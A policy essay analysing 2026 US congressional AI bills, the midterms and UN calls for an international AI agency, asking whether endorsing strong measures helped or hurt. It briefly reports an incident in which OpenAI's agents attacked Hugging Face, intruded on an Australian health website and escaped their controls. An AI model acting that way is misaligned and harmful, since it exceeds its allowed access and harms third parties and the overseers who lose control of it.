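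Some members of Congress were already discussing the subject. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 hearing at which Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. A colleague was working on an "AGI Safety Act". In September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers disclose their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deployment. Their bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

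MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, welcomed this much milder bill because it would give the government information and require the government to look for catastrophic risks (MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*). At least in this case, the ambitious camp did not treat a modest bill as a betrayal, as pragmatists sometimes fear it will.

The statement had no visible effect on the President. In December he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to consider withholding money from states with "onerous" ones, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The statement did influence the data-centre moratorium bill of March 2026, which cites it alongside the 2023 letter.

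### How Democrats split over a modest bill

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies develop AI models.

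Hardly anyone liked the exchange. A commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu and two colleagues refused to support the draft, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Trade unions, civil liberties groups and an AI safety group objected to the limits on state laws. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, wanted to override state laws but said he would look to a different committee for AI legislation. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) contrasts Trahan's difficulties with the reception of a far more radical idea, Sanders's proposal that the federal government take half of the stock of the major AI companies. President Trump told reporters that he would soon discuss government stakes with the companies.

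All this happened three months before anyone announced the superintelligence ban, so the ban can't have caused it. The draft ran into trouble because of what its drafters had offered in exchange for Republican votes. Pragmatists who assume that a modest measure can pass are also making a forecast, and in June that forecast looked doubtful.

The administration was also less predictable than its speeches suggested. That month it asked developers to let the government review new models voluntarily before release. It also imposed export controls that, as Lau and colleagues describe, forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models. It lifted the controls by the end of the month. The administration had used existing powers, without a vote in Congress, to make a leading company take its newest models off the market, which few advisers would have called feasible.

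### Amodei's essay and the President's answer

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it is practically impossible to separate the letter's effect on Congress from the attack's. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their ban on 3 September. The following week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

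In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development and proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, along with coordination among companies and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed with him (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Soares had argued that modest requests look fishy because they don't match the danger, but this much larger request also aroused suspicion. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said only that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

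Later that month Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including Altman, Amodei and Musk. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains that the accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves open the possibility of later regulation, but is voluntary. This promise of audits, which nobody can enforce, came within weeks after the most prominent endorsement of a slowdown so far. Pressure from company heads may have helped to produce the accord, which may also have given the President an easy way to avoid a law.

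### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. Yassamin Ansari was among the original House sponsors, according to The Standard, and Ro Khanna also sponsored it.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as any AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or any AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or loss of power. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had narrowed the first definition since announcing the bill. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only matched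 human performance across a broad range of tasks.

Another prohibition covers "precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to automate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

The separate, temporary pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half the estimated figure for GPT-4. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,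 Sanders* (2026)). The bill would therefore impose a freeze followed by licensing, not a permanent compute cap.

The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, which would probably take years. The sponsors have left the timing partly to the president. A president who disliked the department could delay its appointments, but that would prolong a pause he presumably disliked even more.

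People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

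The new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, backed by export controls and coordination with allies. The sponsors' summaries do not propose an international inspectorate. The American pause does not depend on other countries, and Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, had objected to this. Earlier in the year, Hassabis and Amodei had made their support conditional on other countries taking part.

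The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Neither has become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Who supported the ban, and how opponents attacked it

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill under their own names. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. In 2023, Leahy and Gabe had hoped for statements from the companies' safety teams. Endorsements from a few individuals fall far short of that, but these employees took a risk that people in their position had mostly avoided.

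The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, took a middle position. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". This is roughly what a positive radical flank effect would look like for a moderate group, which can present itself as the reasonable alternative. Steinhauser also did not call a ban absurd or infeasible when he declined to support the bill.

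On the day the bill was announced, before its text was out, ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake that would cost Americans medical breakthroughs and lower prices. Criticism became more precise once the text was available. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor trait. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their description the bill would outlaw systems that people already use.

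This objection is sound, and the sponsors gave their critics the evidence for it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but a company lawyer would rely on the statute, not the interview. Unlike a statement that superintelligence should be illegal, a bill has to include definitions, and opponents can attack those by quoting the sponsors accurately, as pragmatists fear. The flaws in this bill are mostly fixable, but they show that people who endorse a strong measure also need to draft it well.

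### The two milder bills and their sponsors

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both date from 23 July 2026, six weeks before the ban was announced. Obernolte and Trahan split the June draft into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, so that each could go to a single committee.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) |
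| Everyday duties of developers | Obtain a charter, submit plans, get approval before release | Publish safety plans, undergo independent audits, report incidents | Keep the technical means to shut a system down |
| When the government could stop a system | At once for training above 10^25 FLOP; permanently for superintelligence | When the commerce secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | When a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |

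The FRONTIER Act, in the last row, does not fit the usual division between modest and strong measures. Most of the bill, whose lead sponsor is a Republican, is modest, but its emergency clause would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development of a model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The clause would write a conditional pause into law. It draws less criticism than the ban, probably because nothing would stop on the day it took effect. It would also depend on the commerce secretary, who serves the president, and the current president calls the danger a hoax.

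The Kill Switch Act revives the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. Two years after Newsom vetoed that bill, the requirement had a Republican co-author in the House, and the President had spoken in favour of kill switches. The idea had become more respectable, more likely because people had seen a developer fail to contain its agents than because of anyone's campaign.

The FRONTIER Act started with five co-sponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. By 18 November it had eleven, from both parties. If open endorsement of a ban damaged modest bills, one might expect sponsors to withdraw after September, but nothing suggests that any did.

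This is mild evidence against a backlash. The six additional members may have joined before the ban's announcement, and some may have joined because of the attack on Hugging Face. Co-sponsoring a bill also requires little of a member. No comparable count of the Kill Switch Act's sponsors has been found, but its Republican co-author, Nathaniel Moran, was comfortable enough with the subject in November to become a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation.

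*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, its most important Republican supporter, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require developers to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

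The election explains the change on state laws, since Democrats no longer need to offer as much for Republican support. The capacity to automate AI research is the first precursor trait in the Sanders-Casar bill. Trahan's disclosure rule would require companies to report this capacity, which Sanders and Casar want to prohibit. Their bill may well have put the subject on the agenda, but Anthropic had been publishing figures on how much of its own research its models do, so Trahan had other reasons to think of it.

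### The midterms, the ballot measures and the money

In the 3 November elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

Encouraged by the result, Ansari asked the day after the vote for a pause and a superintelligence ban to head the Democratic agenda from the first day. But Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that people oppose data centres largely because of electricity bills, noise and pollution. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one answer. Someone who voted to keep a data centre out of town may have no opinion about superintelligence, or may support building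 it elsewhere.

A few winning candidates had clearly endorsed strong measures. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, adapted the Sanders-Casar proposal and called for a ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence won a House seat in the same state after campaigning against data centres and for a pause on AI development. Their wins show that a candidate can endorse such measures and win, at least in a very good year for Democrats. To learn whether the endorsements helped or hurt them, one would have to compare their results with those of similar Democrats who kept quiet about such measures.

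Wiener also won a House seat in California. His agenda for Congress includes transparency, independently verified safety standards, protection for whistleblowers and fines. Although opponents called his bill extreme, he is arriving in Washington as one of the more moderate voices on AI.

Both sides spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that by September the industry's groups had mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and had sometimes cancelled each other out. The elections were therefore a poor test of whether industry spending can defeat politicians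 who endorse a ban.

Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they had doubts about the industry's enormous spending.

### Plans for the Congress of January 2027

Democratic leaders plan mainly modest measures. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, lists bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced systems and liability for harm. Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate majority, named consumers' energy costs as one of his priorities.

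The strong proposals come mostly from the party's progressive wing. Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in early November. Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of RSI until a list of safeguards was in place. Both have moved from a complete ban on superintelligence to a narrower target, which may be easier to define and defend. Lieu plans to push the Kill Switch Act again.

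A group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development. The group modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Sanders told the Senate that week that AI should count as a national emergency.

The Democrats had still not agreed on a bill by 4 December. They disagreed about overriding state laws and about whether to create a new committee, which some incoming committee leaders opposed because it would take work away from their own committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Eleven other parts of the June draft, mostly bills about research, training and education, had passed a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.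 If even those bills wait for months, a proposal's slow progress in Congress is little evidence of how radical it is.

Chip controls have moved faster. In November a spying scandal around Nvidia, which no advocate could have planned for, led members of both parties to seek tighter export rules in the annual defence bill. Both party leaders in the House supported the idea, and the proposals under discussion included the Chip Security Act. Levin's ratchet works in roughly this way, with a limited provision attached to a package that Congress has to pass.

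### Did the endorsements change anyone's mind?

Congress was far more willing to discuss strong measures in the autumn of 2026 than it had been in 2023. The ambitious camp would like to credit years of plain speaking. The difficulty is how much else happened in the same few months:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Sanders introduces the data-centre moratorium |
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft |
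| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; "Pacing the Frontier" appears |
| 23 July | Members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce the superintelligence ban |
| 7–11 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12–14 September | Amodei publishes his essay and Trump rejects it |
| 23–24 September | Sanders and Casar introduce the ban |
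| 3 November | Midterm elections |

Almost any event in this sequence could have caused almost any later one, so it helps to look at the reasons lawmakers gave. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors' announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the Hugging Face attack at length and quotes messages the agents sent one another. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members also cited agents that had escaped their controls when they asked their leaders that month to speed up pending AI oversight bills. The Wall Street Journal, in the article Hindustan Times carried, linked the rush of proposals in the second week of September to Coxon's warning.

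Politicians rarely admit that a lobbyist or an open letter changed their minds, so their stated reasons understate the influence of advocates. Still, those reasons are some evidence that the incidents mattered more. None of the politicians credited the ban's announcement, and it came only days before the rush.

The dates rule out the incidents as the only cause. Sanders proposed his moratorium almost four months before the attack, citing the open letters of 2023 and 2025. The FRONTIER Act also grew out of a draft from before the attack. So a strong and a modest proposal were both ready when agents broke into Hugging Face, and people who had spoken openly had helped prepare the strong one. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 had a similar effect on governments already arguing about CFCs.

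Coxon's resignation complicates this assessment because it was itself a case of open speech. One policy adviser thought it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. If one frank employee can have that much effect, the ambitious camp's advice looks better. But his message spread because of its warning, and Levin had distinguished warnings from requests for a radical policy.

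When it announced the ban, Sanders's office also cited the companies' own safety pledges. It quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, and similar promises that OpenAI and Meta made in 2025, and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them. As critics had expected, such policies made rapid development look respectable for a time, but Sanders and Casar then used them to argue for a ban. A pragmatist may fairly call this a ratchet, though the companies surely did not intend it.

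There was also some backlash. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, questioned in social media posts whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about extinction. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. A former Trump adviser called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". In the same week, Cruz described the risks as "scary stuff" on television and said he hoped to make progress on a testing bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz's suspicion of the people who gave the warning did not stop him from supporting a modest measure.

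### What politicians endorsed and what became law

Alfour's critics doubted that lawmakers who sign a statement would also vote for a law. The American cases give them reason to keep doubting:

| Measure | Type | Furthest step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Modest | Law since 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | Modest | Passed both chambers, vetoed in 2024 |
| White House accord with six companies | Modest and voluntary | Signed |
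| Data-centre restrictions | Local limits, mostly for local reasons | Over 40 ballot measures approved |
| FRONTIER Act | Modest, with an emergency power to stop development | Introduced, eleven co-sponsors |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Modest, with a power to order shutdowns | Introduced |
| Data-centre moratorium | Strong | Referred to a Senate committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Strong | Referred to committees in both chambers |

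The ambitious camp can fairly say that a superintelligence ban is no longer taboo. A senator and the chair of a large caucus have sponsored one, AI company employees have signed in support, and a new senator won his seat after promising something similar. Advisers who predicted that such talk would end a conversation in Washington were wrong about 2026, though they may have been right about 2023. The camp can also say that no modest bill visibly lost support because of the ban.

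Pragmatists can answer that the table's only binding rules on frontier developers came from a bill that its author had made milder. They can also argue that the ban risks tying AI safety to one party, because its known sponsors all caucus with the Democrats. That risk is real, since FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act each began with authors from both parties. But the modest bills of 2026 have not passed Congress either, so pragmatists can't claim that their approach has worked there.

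Any AI law in 2027 also has to get past the President. If he vetoes a bill and every member votes, Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Even if every Democrat agreed, and not all do yet, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republican senators just to end a filibuster. An audit bill might conceivably win that many after another serious incident, but it is very hard to see where the Sanders-Casar bill would get the votes.

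The likely veto also means that a sponsor's praise for a compute cap does little harm to a separate audit bill, which would probably not become law anyway. The same praise could do much more harm to a short provision in the defence bill, which could become law and needs votes from both parties. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could put AI rules into such must-pass bills and that the chance of legislation was much higher than people expected. If he is right, the members who negotiate those provisions have much more reason to say little about a ban than members like Sanders, who are not negotiating them.

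## What followed calls for an international agency

An American law could not limit training runs in China, so many people who want a compute cap also want an international agency to enforce it. Calls for such an agency began in 2023, before any of the bills in Congress.

### What people endorsed in 2023

OpenAI made the most specific call. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence projects would probably need something like an IAEA eventually. The agency would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but would let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Altman and his colleagues thus endorsed inspection powers, but "eventually" left the timing open.

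António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was vaguer. Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* reports that in June 2023 he cited experts in calling AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. He said he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, whose expertise and limited regulatory functions he praised, but that only member states could create one. In July he also mentioned the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models. The climate panel assesses research, and the aviation body agrees technical standards that national regulators enforce. Only the IAEA sends inspectors, so his support for all three models leaves open whether he wants international inspections of data centres.

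That October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he wanted to begin with a scientific panel like the one on climate, add a shared research institute later, and perhaps one day have a body like the IAEA that audits AI systems. All these men had compared AI to nuclear technology, but only OpenAI's leaders had clearly asked for inspections.

### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

By March 2024 the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The problems seemed too varied, and relations between the great powers too difficult, for one global body. Many experts expected several overlapping institutions instead.

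Guterres had meanwhile appointed an advisory body of 39 experts. In their final report, in September 2024, they did not recommend an agency, but wrote that countries might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. This resembles a conditional endorsement, but the experts did not define "more serious", so nobody could tell when the condition had been met.

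Governments agreed that month on a Global Digital Compact, which led to a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established the panel in 2025, and the first dialogue took place on 6–7 July 2026, according to the timeline in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Three years after Guterres said he would favour an agency, governments had built something like the mildest of his three models. A pragmatist could call this a first step. Talk of an IAEA-style agency did not prevent governments from creating a modest institution, though they might have created a panel without such talk.

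Interest in strong measures was lowest around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies and researchers had to present their safety work in hotels around the city. In July, Bayer (2025) judged in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* that a binding agreement among the major powers was not yet in prospect. The same month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, mainly to share the technology and coordinate rules rather than to restrict development.

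### Leicht's argument, and some replies

On 31 March 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that international agreements made before dangerous systems appear are "nearly impossible". He thought that the countries that matter most didn't want a deal, and that advocates were wrong to treat this as a coordination problem in which a clever enough design would satisfy everyone.

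The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so other countries can offer it little on AI that would justify a concession. If China led the effort to create an international agency, Washington would distrust anyone who joined. Both countries would have to let outsiders examine secrets that they increasingly guard. Middle powers have few frontier companies and little leverage, and the leading countries may see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

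Leicht also thought that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Even if every government accepted a treaty text today, several would change their minds about AI before they could sign it. His example is the EU's AI Act, which officials began as a technical law about consumer products. When AI became politically important, heads of government reopened compromises their officials had made, and the law nearly failed.

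He therefore expected narrow deals, made hurriedly after something had gone wrong. His model was the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of China and Russia, though he admitted it did not last. To prepare for such moments, he wanted advocates to inform middle powers about AI and write short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt at an emergency meeting.

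One of Leicht's examples weakens his case for thinking small. The Washington Naval Treaty also came late, after years of expensive shipbuilding, but it made the great powers scrap warships. So a reactive agreement can be strong. One reader similarly replied that narrow policies were unlikely to save humanity and that it was better to bet on a crisis making far stronger policies possible. Another thought people should pursue both approaches.

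Leicht's view later gained support from *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 research paper from the British think tank Chatham House. The paper argues that a lasting system may emerge only in a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than cooperating. Supporters of an agency still have reason to speak up before then, because leaders who need a text quickly are more likely to use one they have already heard of. But both arguments suggest that supporters should judge their success by what happens after an accident.

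IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, whose author worked at the OECD and prepared G20 summits, offers a better reply to Leicht's argument about speed. Diplomacy need not be slow, since governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the 1970s oil shock and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. However, the energy agency's founders were mostly allies with a shared problem, and did not need their main rival to join. The article also describes how the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States from it.

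### The return in September 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the calls returned within weeks. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for agreed international "red lines" (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). A week later he called voluntary self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk*, 2026).

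Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon nominated by Tonga as one of eight candidates to succeed Guterres, made the most direct comparison with nuclear weapons. She said on 16 September that governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future. In the interview, which Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) carried from the news agency AFP, she did not describe an agency or say what inspectors would do.

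Other candidates were more careful. Olara Otunnu of Uganda proposed a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI (TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*). This body might draft safety rules, but Otunnu did not propose giving it inspectors. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, had rejected the comparison at a debate in July. He said the "diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult, and he preferred a platform where countries would write rules together (Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race*).

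Grossi knows better than almost anyone what inspections require, so advocates should take his doubt seriously. His doubt applies better to small models than to frontier training, which takes place in a few very large data centres. He was also seeking a job that required the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China, so he, like any serious candidate, had a reason not to propose inspecting their laboratories.

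On 17 September, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) in TIME. They argued that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü's experience is relevant because the OPCW inspects private chemical plants as well as military sites.

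Four days later, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong measures. More than 30 countries eventually backed the declaration. In IPS Journal, the former OECD official says the countries' proposal included mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI. But by another account, the signatories agreed only to build on existing UN mechanisms and explore whether they needed a new institution, which would not commit any government to accepting one.

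Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. According to Aguirre, the three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Altman's company had asked for more in 2023, when the danger was more speculative. Altman's audience had also changed, since the Council includes the governments that would have to accept inspections.

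Aguirre welcomed the week's appeals but thought they lacked practical solutions. He did not ask for an agency either. He wanted every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements from its market. The power to deny market access partly answers Leicht's claim that middle powers have no leverage. The EU could probably use it effectively, but a company might leave a small country rather than comply.

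### Washington's refusal and the talks with China

The United States had rejected global control of AI well before these appeals. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, opposed any effort by international bodies to govern AI centrally. On 22 September 2026, the day after the Finnish-Norwegian declaration, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News.

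This is a clear refusal from the government whose consent an agency needs most. But it isn't good evidence of backlash. The position was already a year old, so the appeals did not cause it, though they may have hardened it or given Trump a chance to restate it.

Three days later, after Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House, his administration announced an agreement with China. Axios reported that the two governments had set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and what the Americans called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government called it a dialogue on AI. The next exchange was due by November, but no published result has come to light.

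This outcome closely fits Leicht's forecast, since the deal was narrow and followed an incident. It also suggests that Trump objects more to a worldwide body than to arrangements with a rival. The executive council in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would at first include only the United States and China, so the treaty's supporters might do better to ask for talks between the two countries than for a UN agency.

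However, a channel for incidents does not set any limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear weapons nine years later. The hotline did not bind either side to accept those limits. If AI diplomacy moves at the same pace, it will produce a compute cap in 2035.

Governments have a practical reason to want such channels. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website in June 2026, and the company didn't tell Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to a department's generic email address. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to Altman, but even after the intrusion he began with a modest domestic measure, a task force to review how his own government handles AI incidents.

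### The Barbados summit

When reporters suggested in September that the General Assembly would be a good time for an AI summit, Guterres said there was no time to prepare one (La Nación's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*). He thought the countries with the most advanced AI should start by contacting one another and agreeing on some common guardrails.

Two months later he addressed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. On 23 November he asked UN members to create, by next year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reports. He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks, and minimum requirements for independent supervision, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*.

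Unlike his 2023 remarks, the request had a deadline. But he did not repeat the idea of an IAEA-style agency, and "oversight" could mean anything from an annual review of companies' reports to inspectors with a right of entry. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so somebody else will have to meet the deadline. In mid-October the leading candidate was Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica, who thought the UN had become too risk-averse (The Straits Times' *Rebeca Grynspan, frontrunner to be next UN chief*).

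A Secretary-General's deadlines have little force in any case. According to the United Nations record, Guterres used the 2025 Security Council debate to ask again for a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that kill without human control. In September 2026, ministers in New York were still calling for negotiations to begin. In Barbados, Guterres again asked for action against these weapons. The AI framework would be harder to agree on because it would restrict companies as well as armies, and because the United States has already rejected global control.

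### British lawmakers and binding rules

ControlAI's campaign in Britain targeted lawmakers, and Alfour reported that 112 of them supported it. The statement they backed described superintelligent AI as a danger to national and global security. It called for Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but not for a ban, a compute cap or an international agency.

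A lawmaker could sign the ControlAI campaign's statement, vote for an audit law and consider the promise kept. ControlAI's own aim is stronger. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its founder, Miotti (2026), wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill to do this. At the General Assembly that month, Britain proposed global principles, which were milder than what the lawmakers had requested.

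This is a poor test of open endorsement, because the campaign never had the votes to force the government to act. By the count of Alfour's critic, only about 5% of the House of Commons supported it. Ministers had also begun to delay the bill by early 2025, probably before most of the 112 had signed, and nothing suggests that the campaign made them delay it further. A fairer test would be whether supporters were more likely than similar colleagues who had not signed to vote for a strong amendment when a relevant bill came before them.

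### Who endorsed what

The table lists the main endorsements and what had followed by early December 2026. The endorsements did not necessarily cause the results in the last column.

| Who and when | Position | What they endorsed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and two colleagues, May 2023 | Leaders of OpenAI | An agency to inspect and audit the largest projects and restrict deployment, eventually | No agency |
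| Guterres, June 2023 | UN Secretary-General | An agency inspired by the IAEA, if member states created one | A scientific panel and a global dialogue |
| Hassabis, October 2023 | Head of Google DeepMind | A scientific panel first, perhaps an auditing body one day | The UN created a panel in 2025 |
| 112 British lawmakers, by 2026 | Members of both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems | No government bill as of September 2026 |
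| A-Baki, 16 September 2026 | Candidate for Secretary-General | Regulating AI like nuclear weapons | Another candidate led in October |
| Robinson and Üzümcü, 17 September 2026 | Former president of Ireland; former head of the OPCW | Governing AI as governments have governed other global risks | No known official response |
| 22 countries, 21 September 2026 | National governments | Human control of AI; descriptions differ on whether they proposed an agency | Support grew to more than 30 countries |
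| Altman, Amodei and Delangue, 23 September 2026 | Heads of AI companies | Cooperation, common testing standards and incident disclosure | No known Security Council decision |
| Guterres, 23 November 2026 | Secretary-General with five weeks left in office | A framework with independent oversight by next year | His successor inherits the deadline |

Nobody in the table could create an agency alone, and in 2026 the clearest comparisons with nuclear control came from a candidate and from people who had left office. This fits the suspicion that people find it easier to endorse an agency when they will never have to choose its inspectors, pay for them or let them into a national laboratory.

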